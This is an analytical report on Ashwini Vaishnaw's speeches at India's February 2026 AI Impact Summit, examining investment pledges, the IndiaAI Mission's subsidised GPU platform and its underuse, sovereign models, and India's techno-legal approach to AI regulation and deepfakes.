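# Ashwini Vaishnaw's speeches at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

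## What was the summit, and what did Vaishnaw say there?

Ashwini Vaishnaw is India's Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, and he also heads the ministries of Railways and of Information and Broadcasting. His electronics ministry (MeitY) organised the India AI Impact Summit, which was scheduled for 16–20 February 2026 at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi and extended by a day. As host minister, he spoke almost daily to reporters, researchers, young developers and visiting heads of government. Together, the speeches are a fairly complete statement of what the Indian government wants from AI.

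The summit was the fourth in a series and the first held in the Global South. The series began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, followed by a summit in Seoul in 2024 and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired. As the titles changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", the emphasis changed too. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some policymakers said the event continued a turn from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris. The New Delhi summit produced a non-binding statement, the New Delhi Declaration, and two voluntary pledges by AI companies.

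A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but developers now use them to train and run most AI models. "Compute" is the computing power these chips supply, and policymakers now treat it as a resource that a country can be short of, like land or electricity. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Few companies outside the United States and China can build one, and by Nolan's account those two countries control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Much of what Vaishnaw said in February responded to this concentration.

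### The addresses, day by day

The government appears to have published no full transcript of these addresses, so their wording depends on news agencies and short official summaries.

On 17 February, the second day of the summit, Vaishnaw told reporters there that AI is the fifth industrial revolution, according to News On AIR's *AI Is the Fifth Industrial Revolution* (2026). (The first four are usually given as steam, electricity, computers and the networking of machines.) He argued that AI was spreading quickly in India because of its digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which private firms build services. At a press conference the same day, he said that India expected more than $200 billion of AI investment in two years. He also promised to seek a consensus among world leaders on the responsible use of AI, and said that legislation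 alone could not deal with its problems, as News On AIR reported in *India Expects Over $200 Billion AI Investment in Next Two Years* (2026).

The next day, he opened the Research Symposium on AI and Its Impact before a more academic audience of researchers, policymakers and people from industry. Editorji's *India focused on practical applications of AI to solve population-scale challenges* quoted him describing India's interest as "AI in the edge, AI for use cases, AI for solving real-world problems". Edge AI runs on or near the user's device, such as a phone, and does not depend on a distant data centre. He named health care, agriculture and climate change as the problems he had in mind, and asked the researchers for concrete suggestions on how to make AI safe.

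Vaishnaw then gave the welcome address at the inaugural ceremony on 19 February, where he set out the five layers of India's AI policy. Modi gave the keynote, Macron shared the stage, and some of the most powerful people in technology were in the audience, according to The Free Press Journal (2026).

On 20 February he held another press conference to close the week, alongside MeitY's senior civil servant and the foreign ministry's spokesman. He called the summit a "grand success", said the exhibition had drawn more than 500,000 visitors, and announced investment pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion more from venture capital. He said the important thing was that "the world has confidence in India's role in the new AI age" (Asianet Newsable, *India gets $250B infra, $20B VC pledges at AI Summit*, 2026, quoting the ANI news agency). He also promised a second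 phase of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's funded programme for AI computing, models, data, skills, start-ups and safety research.

An Indian trade magazine published "edited excerpts" of his remarks that read like a single speech but appear to combine several. The layer-by-layer passage matches reports of the welcome address, but the "fifth industrial revolution", the $200 billion and the plan to order more chips come from 17 February. The excerpts also give two figures for the government's existing stock of GPUs, 38,000 and, a few lines later, 13,000. LexisNexis' *India aims to build consensus to harness AI for public good* (2026), a repost of a news report on the 17 February briefing, has 38,000 in the sentence where the magazine has 13,000. The excerpts are useful for his general line of thought but unreliable for dating quotations.

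### The five layers

A technology "stack" is a set of layers in which each depends on the one beneath it. The stack Vaishnaw described on 19 February runs from what the user sees down to the power station. BestMediaInfo gave the fullest account of his description.

Applications are at the top, and he said that real returns and mass impact would come from them. He listed health care, farming, education, logistics, design and financial services. He had explained more of his reasoning at the World Economic Forum in Davos a month earlier, where he predicted that India would become the world's biggest supplier of AI services by studying how a client's business works and fitting AI to it. India's IT industry already does this kind of work, but it is under strain from AI, as he conceded in the welcome address when he spoke of retraining its workers.

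Models come second, and he tied them to sovereignty. A sovereign model is one built in India and under Indian control, usually meant to work in Indian languages. He said very large models would keep pushing the frontier, but smaller, more specialised ones could serve over 90 per cent of uses at a lower cost per token (the fragment of text by which suppliers meter and charge for AI). At Davos he had put the figure at 95 per cent, for models of 20 to 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The press reports cited no study for either figure. Even if one of them is right, the remaining uses could include the work that customers pay most for.

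Small models are cheap, which is a reason to use them but not to build them in India, since a cheap foreign model would do as well. The reasons to build them in India are that foreign developers serve some languages badly and that India might lose access to foreign models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the opposite advice at the same summit. He said complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country and governments should build their own capabilities on top of American technology.

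The third layer is compute. *Vision to democratise technology, deploy at scale* (Lokmat Times, 2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying, "We treat compute as a public good." He pointed to a shared platform that rents GPUs cheaply to start-ups, researchers and students.

The fourth layer was infrastructure, by which he chiefly meant data centres. He expected policy to attract them: India would offer skilled people and rules that investors trust, and the world's data would come to India for storage and processing. The main policy is a tax break in the 2026–27 budget. EconoTimes' *India's Goyal Cites $200 Billion in Data Center Investment Potential* (2026) explained that the tax break runs to 2047 and covers foreign companies that sell cloud services to the world from data centres in India, with an Indian reseller in the arrangement.

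Energy supports the rest. Vaishnaw said that more than half of India's power generation capacity is now clean, that recent reforms would let nuclear plants supply steady clean power, and that the national grid had been "practically rebuilt" in a decade. Capacity is the most that power stations could produce at any moment, whereas generation is what they actually produce over a year, and solar panels produce nothing at night. If a country has 100 gigawatts of solar panels and 100 gigawatts of coal plants, half its capacity is clean. But if the panels average 20 per cent of their maximum over the year and the coal plants 65 per cent, clean sources supply 20 of every 85 units of electricity, which is less than a quarter. These percentages are only illustrative, and hydroelectric and nuclear plants would narrow the gap. Data centres run day and night, however, so the capacity figure is a poor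 guide to how clean their electricity will be. Vaishnaw's appeal to nuclear power for the steady part of the load suggests that he knows this.

The phrase "democratising technology" connects the five layers. Vaishnaw credited it to Modi and explained it as deploying AI at scale and making it accessible to all. The government's Press Information Bureau went further in *India's AI Moment*, a note of 17 February 2026, writing that democratisation "means more than access to finished applications" and also includes computing power, datasets and models. On that reading, applications bring the benefits to the public, small models and subsidised chips keep the price down, and data centres and power stations provide the supply.

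The fourth layer fits least well. The same note contrasts India with countries where a few corporations hold the advanced AI infrastructure. Yet hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, accounted for more than 80 per cent of the data-centre space that customers took up in India in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India's data centre industry* (2026). The shared platform may widen access to GPUs, but the much larger private build-out, which the tax break encourages, mostly serves a handful of firms.

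### 118 countries and the biggest summit so far

Vaishnaw opened the welcome address by calling the event "the biggest AI summit so far", with participation from 118 countries. The next day the foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, gave the number as a hundred countries, with 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial-level delegations, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026). NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a later government summary, reports delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations. These figures don't contradict Vaishnaw's. Jaiswal was probably rounding, and Vaishnaw may have counted countries that sent participants but no official delegation, though nobody seems to have published a list of the countries.

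The description of the summit as the "biggest" is accurate if it refers to attendance. The government's final figure was about 600,000 people in person, most of whom presumably came for the exhibition. The claim is weaker if it refers to political importance. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (NBC News, 2026) reports attendees saying that the summit was open to far more people than its predecessors but drew fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy.

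### The $200 billion

This figure has changed its meaning several times, and it helps to follow it in order.

On 1 February, before the summit, MeitY stated that about $70 billion of data-centre investment was under way in India and that companies had announced about $90 billion. On 17 February Vaishnaw spoke of more than $200 billion over two years, across all five layers. *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* (Kariappa, 2026) described this as an expectation of capital inflows and "not a single cheque being signed today". An Associated Press story published the same day and carried by Fortune (2026) attached the $200 billion to data centres and gave the period as "the next few years". It included plans that Google ($15 billion over five years), Microsoft ($17.5 billion over four) and Amazon ($35 billion by 2030) had announced in 2025, so a good part of the money was not new.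 By 20 February Vaishnaw was speaking of pledges, and the total had risen to $250 billion for infrastructure alone.

The two-year horizon is the weakest part of the claim. Indian conglomerates made the week's largest pledges, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, as Nolan reported. Spread evenly, those pledges would provide a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would add nearly $30 billion on the same assumption, bringing the total from the five biggest investors to roughly $80 billion. Data centre spending isn't even, and there are other investors, but investment would have to accelerate a great deal to reach $200 billion by early 2028.

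Officials' later statements suggest a longer wait. In August the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told his Japanese counterpart that India already had "a commitment of about USD 200 billion from large hyperscalers". The New Indian Express' *Goyal pitches India as data centre hub during Japan visit* (2026), which reported the remark, lists plans that add up to $78.5 billion. IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) gave a similar estimate in July. On 2 September Goyal again described the $200 billion as an amount the government expects. In The Hague on 26 October he spread it over a much longer period, which one Indian outlet reported as seven to eight years and another as eight.

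Companies have continued to propose new investments. In June the data-centre company AirTrunk proposed investing $30 billion and building 5 gigawatts of capacity, as Mehta (2026) reported in *AirTrunk to invest Rs 3 lakh crore in India's cloud, AI segment*. The obstacles that company heads and officials discussed at the September meeting with Goyal were practical: substations, duplicate power lines, land that already has electricity, and the difficulty of buying renewable power across state borders. No official has yet said how much of the $200 billion companies have spent. The closest figure is the $70 billion "under way", which dates from before the summit.

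### First group or second?

In the welcome address, Vaishnaw said Stanford University's AI Index places India "among the leading countries in AI adoption, AI talent ..." (Business Today, 2026). He had cited Stanford more combatively at Davos on 20 January, on a panel that the political-risk analyst Ian Bremmer moderated.

In the transcript of that exchange in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explained that the fund's AI Preparedness Index covers physical infrastructure, workers' skills, how far AI has spread through the economy, and regulation and ethics. She then sorted countries loosely into those who make AI happen, those who watch it happen and those who wonder what is happening. She said the United States, Denmark and Singapore led the index, and named India and Saudi Arabia as emerging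 economies towards its higher end. Bremmer, not Georgieva, placed India in the second group when he asked Vaishnaw whether a country in the "second grouping" should side with the United States or China. Many reports nevertheless described the exchange as a quarrel with the IMF. Storyboard18 (2026), for example, wrote of the IMF's classification of India as a second-tier country.

*'India Clearly In First Group Of AI Powers'* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Vaishnaw as replying, "It's actually in the first". He said he did not know the IMF's criteria, and that Stanford ranked India third in AI penetration and preparedness, and second in talent. According to NDTV (2026), Georgieva later told reporters that the moderator "was speculating" and that the IMF regards India as one of the major forces in developing AI.

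The Stanford ranking is real, but it measures how much AI activity a country has, not its "preparedness". The university's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines measures of research, talent, infrastructure, economic impact, policy, responsible AI and public opinion. India ranked third on 2024 data, up from seventh, behind the United States and China. NDTV noted that India still trailed both in investment and in the most advanced AI development. India's size probably helps it in this ranking. The IMF assesses how ready a whole economy is to absorb AI, which is why Denmark can rank near the top and why Georgieva said that China's size lowers its ranking. India can therefore be third on Stanford's list and well below that on the IMF's without either being wrong. The IMF's measure is arguably more relevant to a policy that promises AI to the whole population.

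## What is the shared computing that he called a public good, and has it arrived?

The compute that Vaishnaw called a public good on 19 February comes from a rental scheme that was then almost a year old. Private data-centre companies buy and run most of the GPUs, the government sets a low price by auction and pays part of the bill, and approved users rent by the hour. The scheme exists and is cheap, but by October 2026 officials were saying that too few people in India used it. There is little sign that the 20,000 extra GPUs Vaishnaw announced at the summit have arrived.

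### The Mission and its money

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.1 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates). The official announcement, PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, set a target of "10,000 or more GPUs".

Computing is one of the Mission's seven parts and gets the largest share of the budget, at more than 40 per cent. AIKosh, the platform for datasets, gets about Rs 200 crore, or less than 2 per cent.

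The government has released little of the Mission's money. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, shows that the government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to Rs 800 crore during the year, and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. The independent site veda.ng, citing a reply to parliament, reports that the Mission's agency had received Rs 401 crore by 9 February 2026, or 3.9 per cent of the Mission's total budget. The state pays its share of the computing bill only when somebody rents a GPU, so the low spending is partly a result of low use and doesn't by itself prove that the Mission has failed.

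### What a start-up pays

MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) explains how the auction works. In August 2024 the ministry invited cloud companies to offer GPUs. Nineteen applied, and ten passed the technical checks. Each of the ten quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it could supply. The lowest bid for each type became its price, and other companies could supply that type only if they matched it. The Mission pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's costs.

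Start-ups, small businesses, academics, students and government bodies can apply to use the shared computing. According to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a start-up needs official recognition and a record of AI work, and a researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent. Applicants register on an online portal and submit a project proposal. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour) get automatic approval each month. Larger requests go to a committee.

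Officials usually quote a price of Rs 65 an hour, about 67 US cents. The Press Information Bureau applied it in February to all of the "38,000 plus high-end GPUs", but it is an average. The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reports Vaishnaw's July 2025 reply to the Lok Sabha, parliament's lower house, in which he gave Rs 65 as the average and Rs 92 as the rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip often used to train large models. The lowest bid for one version of the H100 was Rs 153, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Subtracting the full 40 per cent subsidy leaves Rs 91.80, close to the Rs 92 rate, so the quoted rates evidently assume that subsidy.

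Suppose a start-up wants 10,000 GPU-hours on H100s, enough to run eight of them for about 52 days.

| Price | Rupees per GPU-hour | Cost of 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Published market price, January 2025 | 480 | Rs 4,800,000 (about $49,500) |
| Lowest bid, May 2025, no subsidy | 153 | Rs 1,530,000 (about $15,800) |
| Lowest bid with the full 40 per cent subsidy | 91.80 | Rs 918,000 (about $9,500) |

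The subsidy saves this start-up Rs 612,000. The auction saves it far more than that when compared with the published market price, though large customers rarely pay list prices. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) put global rates at just over Rs 200 an hour. If an H100 costs about that elsewhere, the start-up would pay Rs 2 million without the scheme, and more than half of its savings come from the subsidy.

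The same document gives the platform's rates as under Rs 100 an hour, but that can't be true of every chip. The lowest bid for Nvidia's newer B200 was Rs 323, or about Rs 194 after the full subsidy, and Takshashila reported that MeitY wanted mostly B200s for the expansion.

### 38,000, 13,000 or 7,418?

A GPU can be under contract, installed, assigned to a user or actually in use, and these counts are far apart.

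The 38,000 figure is the number of GPUs that private companies have agreed to supply. Vaishnaw told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that after the first auction companies had offered 18,693 GPUs and already installed 14,461 of them. A second round raised the total on offer to 34,333 in May 2025, but only about 17,300 had been installed by the next month, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Jitin Prasada, MeitY's junior minister, told parliament that 38,231 were under contract by 25 March 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for installed chips in 2026.

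Far fewer GPUs are in use than have been committed. The Economic Times obtained a letter from the Mission's agency to the providers, and veda.ng's summary of it lists 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned and 7,418 in use, or 22 per cent of those committed. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported on 4 March that a fifth were in use. A month earlier, Takshashila put the number in use at 15,114, with just over 300 users. The two counts may use different definitions of "in use", but by either count most of the GPUs were idle or not yet running.

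The figure of 13,000 in the edited excerpts of Vaishnaw's remarks is more likely to be the magazine's mistake for 38,000 than a reference to the 12,638 assigned GPUs or the 12,896 H100s that providers offered in the first round, though it is close to both.

Sources gave three timetables for the 20,000 additional GPUs. The Press Information Bureau wrote "in the coming weeks", while in the excerpts Vaishnaw says that the government would place orders and that the chips would be deployed within six months. Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026) gave the shortest timetable, one week. The first two are compatible if ordering was expected to take weeks and installation months, with the chips deployed by mid-August.

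That doesn't seem to have happened. Five weeks after the summit, the official total was still 38,231. In July Vaishnaw assured technology companies in Hyderabad that India would expand its computing capacity, but Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) gives no number or date. In October officials described an ongoing bidding round for 10,000 new GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). If those are part of the promised 20,000, half of the promised GPUs were still out to tender eight months later.

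Some reports give higher totals. Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) has 45,000 in its headline, and a columnist in Rising Kashmir wrote that more than 58,000 GPUs "now sit in the national pool", which looks like the old total plus the promised GPUs. Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* repeats a count of 62,000 for the wider "ecosystem", but notes that the portal still listed about 38,000.

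### Why so many stood idle

By August the government had approved 237 projects and granted them 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to the ANI news agency's report *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is about ten days of continuous use of 38,231 GPUs. The total almost certainly leaves out the large grants to companies that build models, since one such grant alone is nearly 18 million GPU-hours. Even so, ordinary start-ups and researchers have been using very little of what the platform could supply. In the March count, government bodies had 78 of the 190 projects, more than any other group.

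Telecomlive attributed the low use to long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), people who work with the platform gave more practical reasons. Abhijeet Kate, who runs a cloud consultancy, said that leases last at most seven days, which is risky for a company in the middle of adapting a model. The start-up in the example above would need eight leases in a row. He also said that more than 60 per cent of the start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference (running a finished model for customers). A company that has promised its customers a fixed price for a year needs computing at a predictable price for that year, so a discount that might lapse is of limited use to it. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads an R&D company at the Indian Institute of Science, added that many of the chips suit inference better than training, and that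 the Mission hadn't yet worked out how to run the machines reliably.

The government responded in October by changing the terms for suppliers. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", so providers could sell their computing to anyone in the world at commercial rates. In the new round, the government will also buy five years of GPU time in advance from the winning bidders and allocate it to users as they apply.

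Under the new terms, the government will bear the loss when GPUs stand idle, as providers have until now. If it buys every hour on 10,000 GPUs for five years at about Rs 115 an hour, the average bid so far, it will spend roughly Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half of the Mission's budget, before users pay anything back. The actual contracts may well be smaller. Advance purchase doesn't fix short leases or slow approvals, and if those are keeping users away, the government will have paid for idle GPUs.

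### Is it a public good?

Economists call something a public good if its supplier can't keep anyone from using it and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Street lighting is the usual example. Computing meets neither condition, because the portal turns away applicants who don't qualify and nobody else can use a GPU while a start-up is using it.

Vaishnaw presumably used the term more loosely, to mean a service that the state should make widely available, as it did with digital identity and payments. He has compared the platform to those systems. The comparison is limited, because one more payment adds almost nothing to the system's costs, while one more GPU-hour uses electricity and wears down an expensive chip. When most of the GPUs are idle, though, another user takes no capacity from anyone else, and the rules on who may apply limit access more than any shortage of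 chips.

A published model comes much closer to the economic definition of a public good, because any number of people can copy it. But Takshashila pointed out that the scheme doesn't require users of subsidised computing to share the models or datasets they produce, and the August reply to parliament confirmed that the developers of the sovereign models keep the intellectual property. The think tank would prefer to give users vouchers for any cloud company that meets common standards, on condition that the users publish their results. That would fit the phrase "public good" better than the present scheme, though some companies would refuse to publish.

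Vaishnaw's contrast between India and countries where a handful of companies control the infrastructure also needs qualifying. Sunil Gupta, chief executive of the data-centre company Yotta, said in an interview carried by Vietnam Star that Yotta owns 60 to 70 per cent of India's GPU capacity. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even roughly right, the platform has widened access to the chips while one company still owns most of them.

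The total is also not large by the standards of the leading AI companies. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 38,231 of them would need a little over 50 megawatts. Google plans a 1,000-megawatt data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Even this comparison overstates what the platform can do, because many of its chips are smaller than an H100 and they are spread among 14 or 15 providers, whereas developers of frontier models train on tens of thousands of chips, or more, wired together.

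### The models it is for

The shared computing is meant to support sovereign models as well as give start-ups cheap computing. MeitY called for proposals to build such models in January 2025 and had received 506 by the end of April. It picked Sarvam AI, a start-up, to build an open-source model of 120 billion parameters, and had chosen 12 teams by the time of the summit. By August 2026 it had chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and eight for small language models.

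Sarvam has launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and an app called Indus. BharatGen has released multilingual models, Gnani.AI a speech-to-speech model and Avataar AI a video generator. Most of the models launched at the summit were trained on Nvidia chips in Yotta's data centres, according to Gupta. Indus opened with a waiting list because Sarvam had limited computing to run it on, its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said. Sarvam, the Mission's best-known beneficiary, was therefore short of GPUs at about the time when most of the shared ones were idle. One possible reason is that its grant was for training.

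That grant covers 4,096 H100s for six months, according to press reports summarised by veda.ng. The cost is Rs 246.71 crore, of which the government pays Rs 98.68 crore, or 40 per cent. In return it may take shares in Sarvam. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* links the deal to a funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion. At that price, a 1–2 per cent stake would be worth $15–30 million, compared with a subsidy of about $10 million. On those terms the government is acting more like an investor than a provider of public goods.

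Demand on the platform gives some support to Vaishnaw's claim that smaller models can serve more than 90 per cent of uses. Kate estimates that only a small group of customers trains large models over long periods, and that most want to run chatbots or adapt an existing model, often a foreign one with open weights, which companies can download and adjust for free. But the Mission is funding much larger models than the claim suggests most uses need. Sarvam's model has 105 billion parameters, at least twice the size that Vaishnaw had said at Davos would do for 95 per cent of the work, and the government says BharatGen's plans run to trillions of parameters. The case for models of that size rests more on the risk of losing access to foreign ones.

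The government's Press Information Bureau also wrote during the summit that "many Indian models have been rated better across multiple parameters" than leading international systems. It named no models, rivals or tests and gave no scores, so the claim can't be checked. It could easily be true for some tasks. A model trained on Indian speech or on scanned documents in Indian scripts might handle that material better than a much larger foreign system and still be far behind it in programming or mathematics. Doing better at a specific task is what matters for a farmer's helpline, but it wouldn't show that India has caught up with the leading systems overall.

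### The critics

Sahdev (2026) attacked the policy most directly, in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. He argued that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and chips are out of date within a few years, so a subsidy mostly gives India access sooner, whereas data in India's many languages won't appear unless somebody pays to collect it. The Mission's own auctions support his claim about price, since the lowest bid for a single H100 of the same version fell from Rs 170 to Rs 153 between January and May 2025. His point about ageing chips was weaker when he made it in August, because the providers owned the hardware and carried that risk, but the five-year purchases have since strengthened it.

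Subbarao was more blunt about data, saying that even 50,000 H100s would not be enough for a developer with too little Indian-language material to train on. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, objected to how the government shares out the computing. He would give the subsidised GPUs to a few deserving developers, because scale is so important for frontier models. That is nearly the opposite of democratisation. The Mission has both concentrated its support and spread it, with one very large grant to Sarvam and small ones to hundreds of others.

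Vaishnaw has answered such criticism by arguing that more people should be able to take part. "Technology should not be left in the hands of a few," he said in May 2025, when he announced the second round of GPUs. The number of datasets on AIKosh grew from 367 that month to 7,541 by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, although the count doesn't measure their quality. In Hyderabad in July, Vaishnaw welcomed a proposal for "data trusts", in which universities would hold Indian datasets for particular industries and let start-ups and researchers use them under set rules. He suggested a pilot at the Indian Institute of Technology there.

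### The second phase and an Indian GPU

At the summit Vaishnaw said that IndiaAI Mission 2.0 would come soon, with more money for research, wider use of AI and a larger common compute platform. As of early December 2026 the cabinet doesn't appear to have approved it, and the October auction was still part of the original Mission. In July the cabinet did approve a semiconductor programme, with a budget about twelve times that of the whole IndiaAI Mission (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026).

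Semiconductors matter to sovereignty because every layer above them depends on imported chips. Prasada told parliament in March that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country" (News On AIR, *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*, 2026). A model trained in Mumbai on Nvidia hardware has Indian data and owners, but a foreign export ban could still prevent its successor from being trained.

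The government wants an Indian GPU for this reason. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reported the two-year target along with plans to sell SHAKTI and VEGA, two Indian processor designs. Those are general-purpose processors, and a GPU that can train large models is much harder to design. In November 2026 Vaishnaw said the government was still finalising the roadmap, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Even a finished design would need a factory able to make it, probably a foreign one for the most advanced chips.

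## Why did he say a law was not enough, and why did he later call for one?

At the summit, Vaishnaw argued that a law alone would not contain AI's harms and that India also had to build technical tools. In June 2026 he said the country needed a new AI law. He and his ministry gave up the view, which they still held in February, that India's existing statutes were enough for the time being. But in October he repeated that a law alone would not contain AI's harms.

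### The techno-legal argument

Vaishnaw uses "techno-legal" to describe combining technical tools and law against AI's harms. He had already told a global summit abroad in January that law alone cannot govern the digital age, and that India would pair legislation with homegrown tools to create safeguards that courts would accept, according to *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026).

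Vaishnaw told reporters in New Delhi on 17 February that a law was not enough, and he returned to the point later that week, according to The CSR Journal's *Vaishnaw Emphasizes Balance Between Innovation and Regulation in AI Development* (2026). The bluntest wording is in the edited excerpts of his remarks, which say that containing the harms "cannot be achieved merely through regulation or by passing a law".

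Reports of the speeches give his conclusion but little of his reasoning. He probably meant that a law against deepfakes, for example, would be almost useless without a way to detect them. Deepfakes are realistic fake videos, recordings or images of people. Parliament can ban a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, but the police can't enforce the ban unless somebody can tell that the video is fake and find the copies before most voters have seen it. The person who made it may also be anonymous or abroad.

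He also named the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which he called well balanced, as a model for future legislation. He said India would come down hard on harmful uses and encourage the rest. The Act was an odd example, because nobody could yet know how well its balance worked in practice. It takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (July 2026), a column for privacy professionals.

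### The AI Safety Institute and its tools

The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up under the IndiaAI Mission, handles the technical half of the approach. Vaishnaw described it as a "virtual institute" that works with many academic institutions. Its researchers stay at their own universities. Its job is to do safety research in India and to develop tests, standards and ways of assessing risk that suit Indian conditions, as Nadkarni's August *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) explained. By late July the Mission was supporting 13 "responsible AI" projects on deepfake detection, bias, privacy, risk assessment and explainability (showing why a model gave a particular answer).

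Deepfake detection is the easiest of these to connect to the minister's argument. The Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur is among those working on it. A detector is usually an AI model itself, trained on large numbers of genuine and fake recordings until it learns to spot traces of forgery, such as lips slightly out of step with the speech. It gives each new video a score, and its operators must choose the score above which they will treat a video as fake. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine videos as fake.

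How useful such a tool is depends heavily on where people use it. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine videos. These figures are invented, and they would be good results for a detector. If a platform runs it on a million uploads, of which 1,000 are fake, it correctly flags 950 fakes but also 9,990 genuine videos. Fewer than one in eleven of the flagged videos is a deepfake, so automatically deleting them all would mostly remove real footage.

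Suppose a court has a single disputed video and, before any test, considers it equally likely to be fake or genuine. If the same detector flags that video, there is about a 99 per cent chance that it is fake. Vaishnaw's emphasis on tools that courts can rely on therefore makes sense, since a detector is much stronger as evidence in a dispute than as a filter for everything people post. Detectors also have to keep up with forgers. Vaishnaw said in October that deepfakes were improving quickly and becoming harder for people to spot, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

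Vaishnaw's argument that law needs technical tools is sound, but the tools depend at least as much on law. Even a perfect detector protects nobody until a platform runs it, and somebody has to decide what happens to a flagged video and who is liable when the detector is wrong. Some companies will do this voluntarily to protect their reputations. Others will do it only if a law requires it, and people who make malicious fakes won't label them voluntarily.

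### The policy behind the speeches

Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI* quotes Vaishnaw on conflicts between safety rules and new technology: "Whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation."

MeitY turned that preference into policy on 5 November 2025, when it released its AI Governance Guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties of their own. They set out seven principles, called sutras, and group their recommendations under six areas of governance. They also call for reviewing existing law for gaps in areas such as liability, copyright and the misuse of generative AI, as IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) noted.

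The Press Information Bureau describes the approach as "principle-based, techno-legal" and lists three bodies to carry it out: an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and the AI Safety Institute. The government set up the first in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group. The group coordinates policy between ministries, and the expert committee advises it.

Ravindran, who defended the guidelines when they came out, said they were deliberately not called regulation "because we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption", according to a report that LexisNexis reposted. The same report said that an earlier draft had concentrated on minimising risk, and that the final version scaled this back in favour of innovation with guardrails. But the final version also said that India should draft new laws in the long term as risks emerged.

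The government had told parliament much the same thing. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), it said in a statement to the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that it could rely on existing laws and industry regulators, and that a single law covering every sector was not needed at that stage. That was still the official position when Vaishnaw spoke in February.

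### Deepfakes, children and copyright

India did have binding rules on AI, however. In the month of the summit, the government amended its rules for online platforms, which it can do under the Information Technology Act of 2000 without going back to parliament. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) summarises the changes. The amended rules define "synthetically generated information" as material that AI has created or altered and that looks or sounds real. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements, and educational or design work done in good faith. When a court or a competent authority flags such content, a platform such as X or Instagram must take it down within three hours.

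The rules also require labels on AI-generated content. In an interview that LexisNexis reposted, an official involved in the rules defended labelling as part of people's "right to know" and called it "technologically fairly easy to solve". It is easy for a company that wants to comply, but less so when somebody crops the label out or uses software that never adds one. The government has since proposed requiring the label to stay visible for as long as the image or video is on screen.

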